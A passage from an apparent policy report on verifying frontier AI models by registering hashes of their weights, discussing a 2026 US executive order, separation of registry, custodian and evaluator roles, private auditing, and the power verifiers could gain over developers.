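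President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models and cybersecurity on June 2, 2026. The order encourages developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access, but expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that the access would begin up to 30 days before release. Because participation is voluntary, the order does not require developers to hash, deposit or attest weights.

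NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) quotes the order's phrase "access to covered frontier models", which could by itself mean either a remote connection or a copy of the model's weights. The same passage makes access subject to rules on confidentiality, insider threats and use.

Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), describes the order as voluntary in form and notes its classified benchmarks, which the National Security Agency administers. Classified questions are harder for developers to train for, but they prevent outsiders from judging the tests. If the agency signed a certificate containing the root of the model it had tested, the public could at least learn which weights the result applied to without seeing the questions.

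On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats this as part of a de facto licensing system. ARI likewise complains that the administration regularly blocks releases based on unspecified criteria. Withdrawing a model gives outsiders no evidence about its weights, so they cannot check whether the models that returned in July were the same unless someone recorded a hash of the weights in June.

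### Separating the register, the copies and the tests

A single agency could keep the register of hashes, hold the deposited copies and run the tests. This would be simpler to set up, but the agency could hide its own mistakes. If it damaged a deposit or tested the wrong version, it might be able to alter its records to match. With three separate bodies, the evaluator receives the model from the custodian, computes the root and compares it with the register. This check would expose a wrong file unless at least two bodies made the same mistake or colluded.

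The three jobs also suit different organisations. A register contains only hashes, dates and signatures, so a standards body could run it with a small staff. A custodian needs vaults and guards, while an evaluator needs experts in subjects such as biology and hacking. Separating the jobs offers less protection if one government funds all three bodies and appoints their heads.

International agreements must also settle whether foreign inspectors check developers directly or rely on each country's own regulator. Harack and colleagues expect verifiers to prefer direct checks, which give more reliable information, and the inspected states to prefer a domestic regulator, which can protect their secrets. One compromise is to start with a neutral third party and move gradually towards direct checks.

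### Public examiners, private firms and who pays

Brundage and colleagues describe a regulatory market, in which the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a level of safety, and private organisations compete to design and carry out the technical oversight. The same auditing process could serve developers in several countries. Brundage and colleagues see private auditing as a supplement to government regulation, and leave open whether developers, the wider industry or taxpayers should pay for it.

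ARI argues that the government should do all the examinations at first, because no healthy market of independent verifiers exists today. Private firms could assist later, mainly because the number of models and risks may outgrow the government's capacity. This change would happen separately for each area of risk. In the second phase, the government would work alongside a private firm that the developer chooses. In the final phase, two private firms would share most of the work, one chosen by the developer and one by the government. The government would still conduct some examinations, decide whether safety frameworks are adequate and impose all penalties.

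To keep private firms independent, developers would pay the firms' fees into a fund that the regulator administers. The firms would also have to rotate, and none could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. That limit could be difficult to apply because the blueprint covers only a handful of developers. A firm that gets all its revenue from *n* developers must get at least 1/*n* of it from one of them, so a 20% limit would require at least five clients. The blueprint would adjust the limit to the size of the market.

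ARI would also investigate any marked difference between two examiners' findings. Its investigators would first need to know whether both examiners had tested the same weights. They could check this in seconds if each report contained the root, which is a good reason to add hashes to a scheme that otherwise relies on examiners and documents.

### Power over the developer

The main worry about letting a government hold a model's weights is that it might secretly use the model for its own purposes. The events of June 2026 suggest that a government can stop a company from offering a model without having a copy. With a copy, it could force the model off the market and keep using it. Publishing a hash of the weights avoids this risk because it doesn't give the government a copy.

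A verifier can gain power over the developer even without holding the weights. Harack and colleagues discuss chips that work only with a current licence. A verifier that issues these licences gains some arbitrary control over whether the other side can use its own hardware. Several parties could issue them jointly, but if all of them must agree, each has a veto, and destroying one party's key would stop all future licences. Rival states might still accept this if both sides were equally exposed, as they are under nuclear deterrence.

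A verifier could also use secret tests to spy. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a verifier could test whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern and so discover a weakness in the other side's forces. The developer would want to inspect the tests first, but a dishonest developer could use what it saw to train a model that passes them. Harack and colleagues suggest giving neutral parties more access to the tests than either side has, but do not claim to have solved the problem.

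A neutral data centre gives its host country some influence too, since the host could threaten to shut it down. Harack and colleagues propose reducing this risk by building several centres in different countries. For deposited weights, a split key can prevent the government from opening the file alone. The law could also limit what the government may do with the model and require the custodian to log every use.

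In an emergency, ARI would let senior officials halt a model's development or recall the model from service, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order could identify the model by its root, so everyone knew which weights it covered. It would also have to cover altered copies, because a developer could otherwise change a single weight and claim the order no longer applied.
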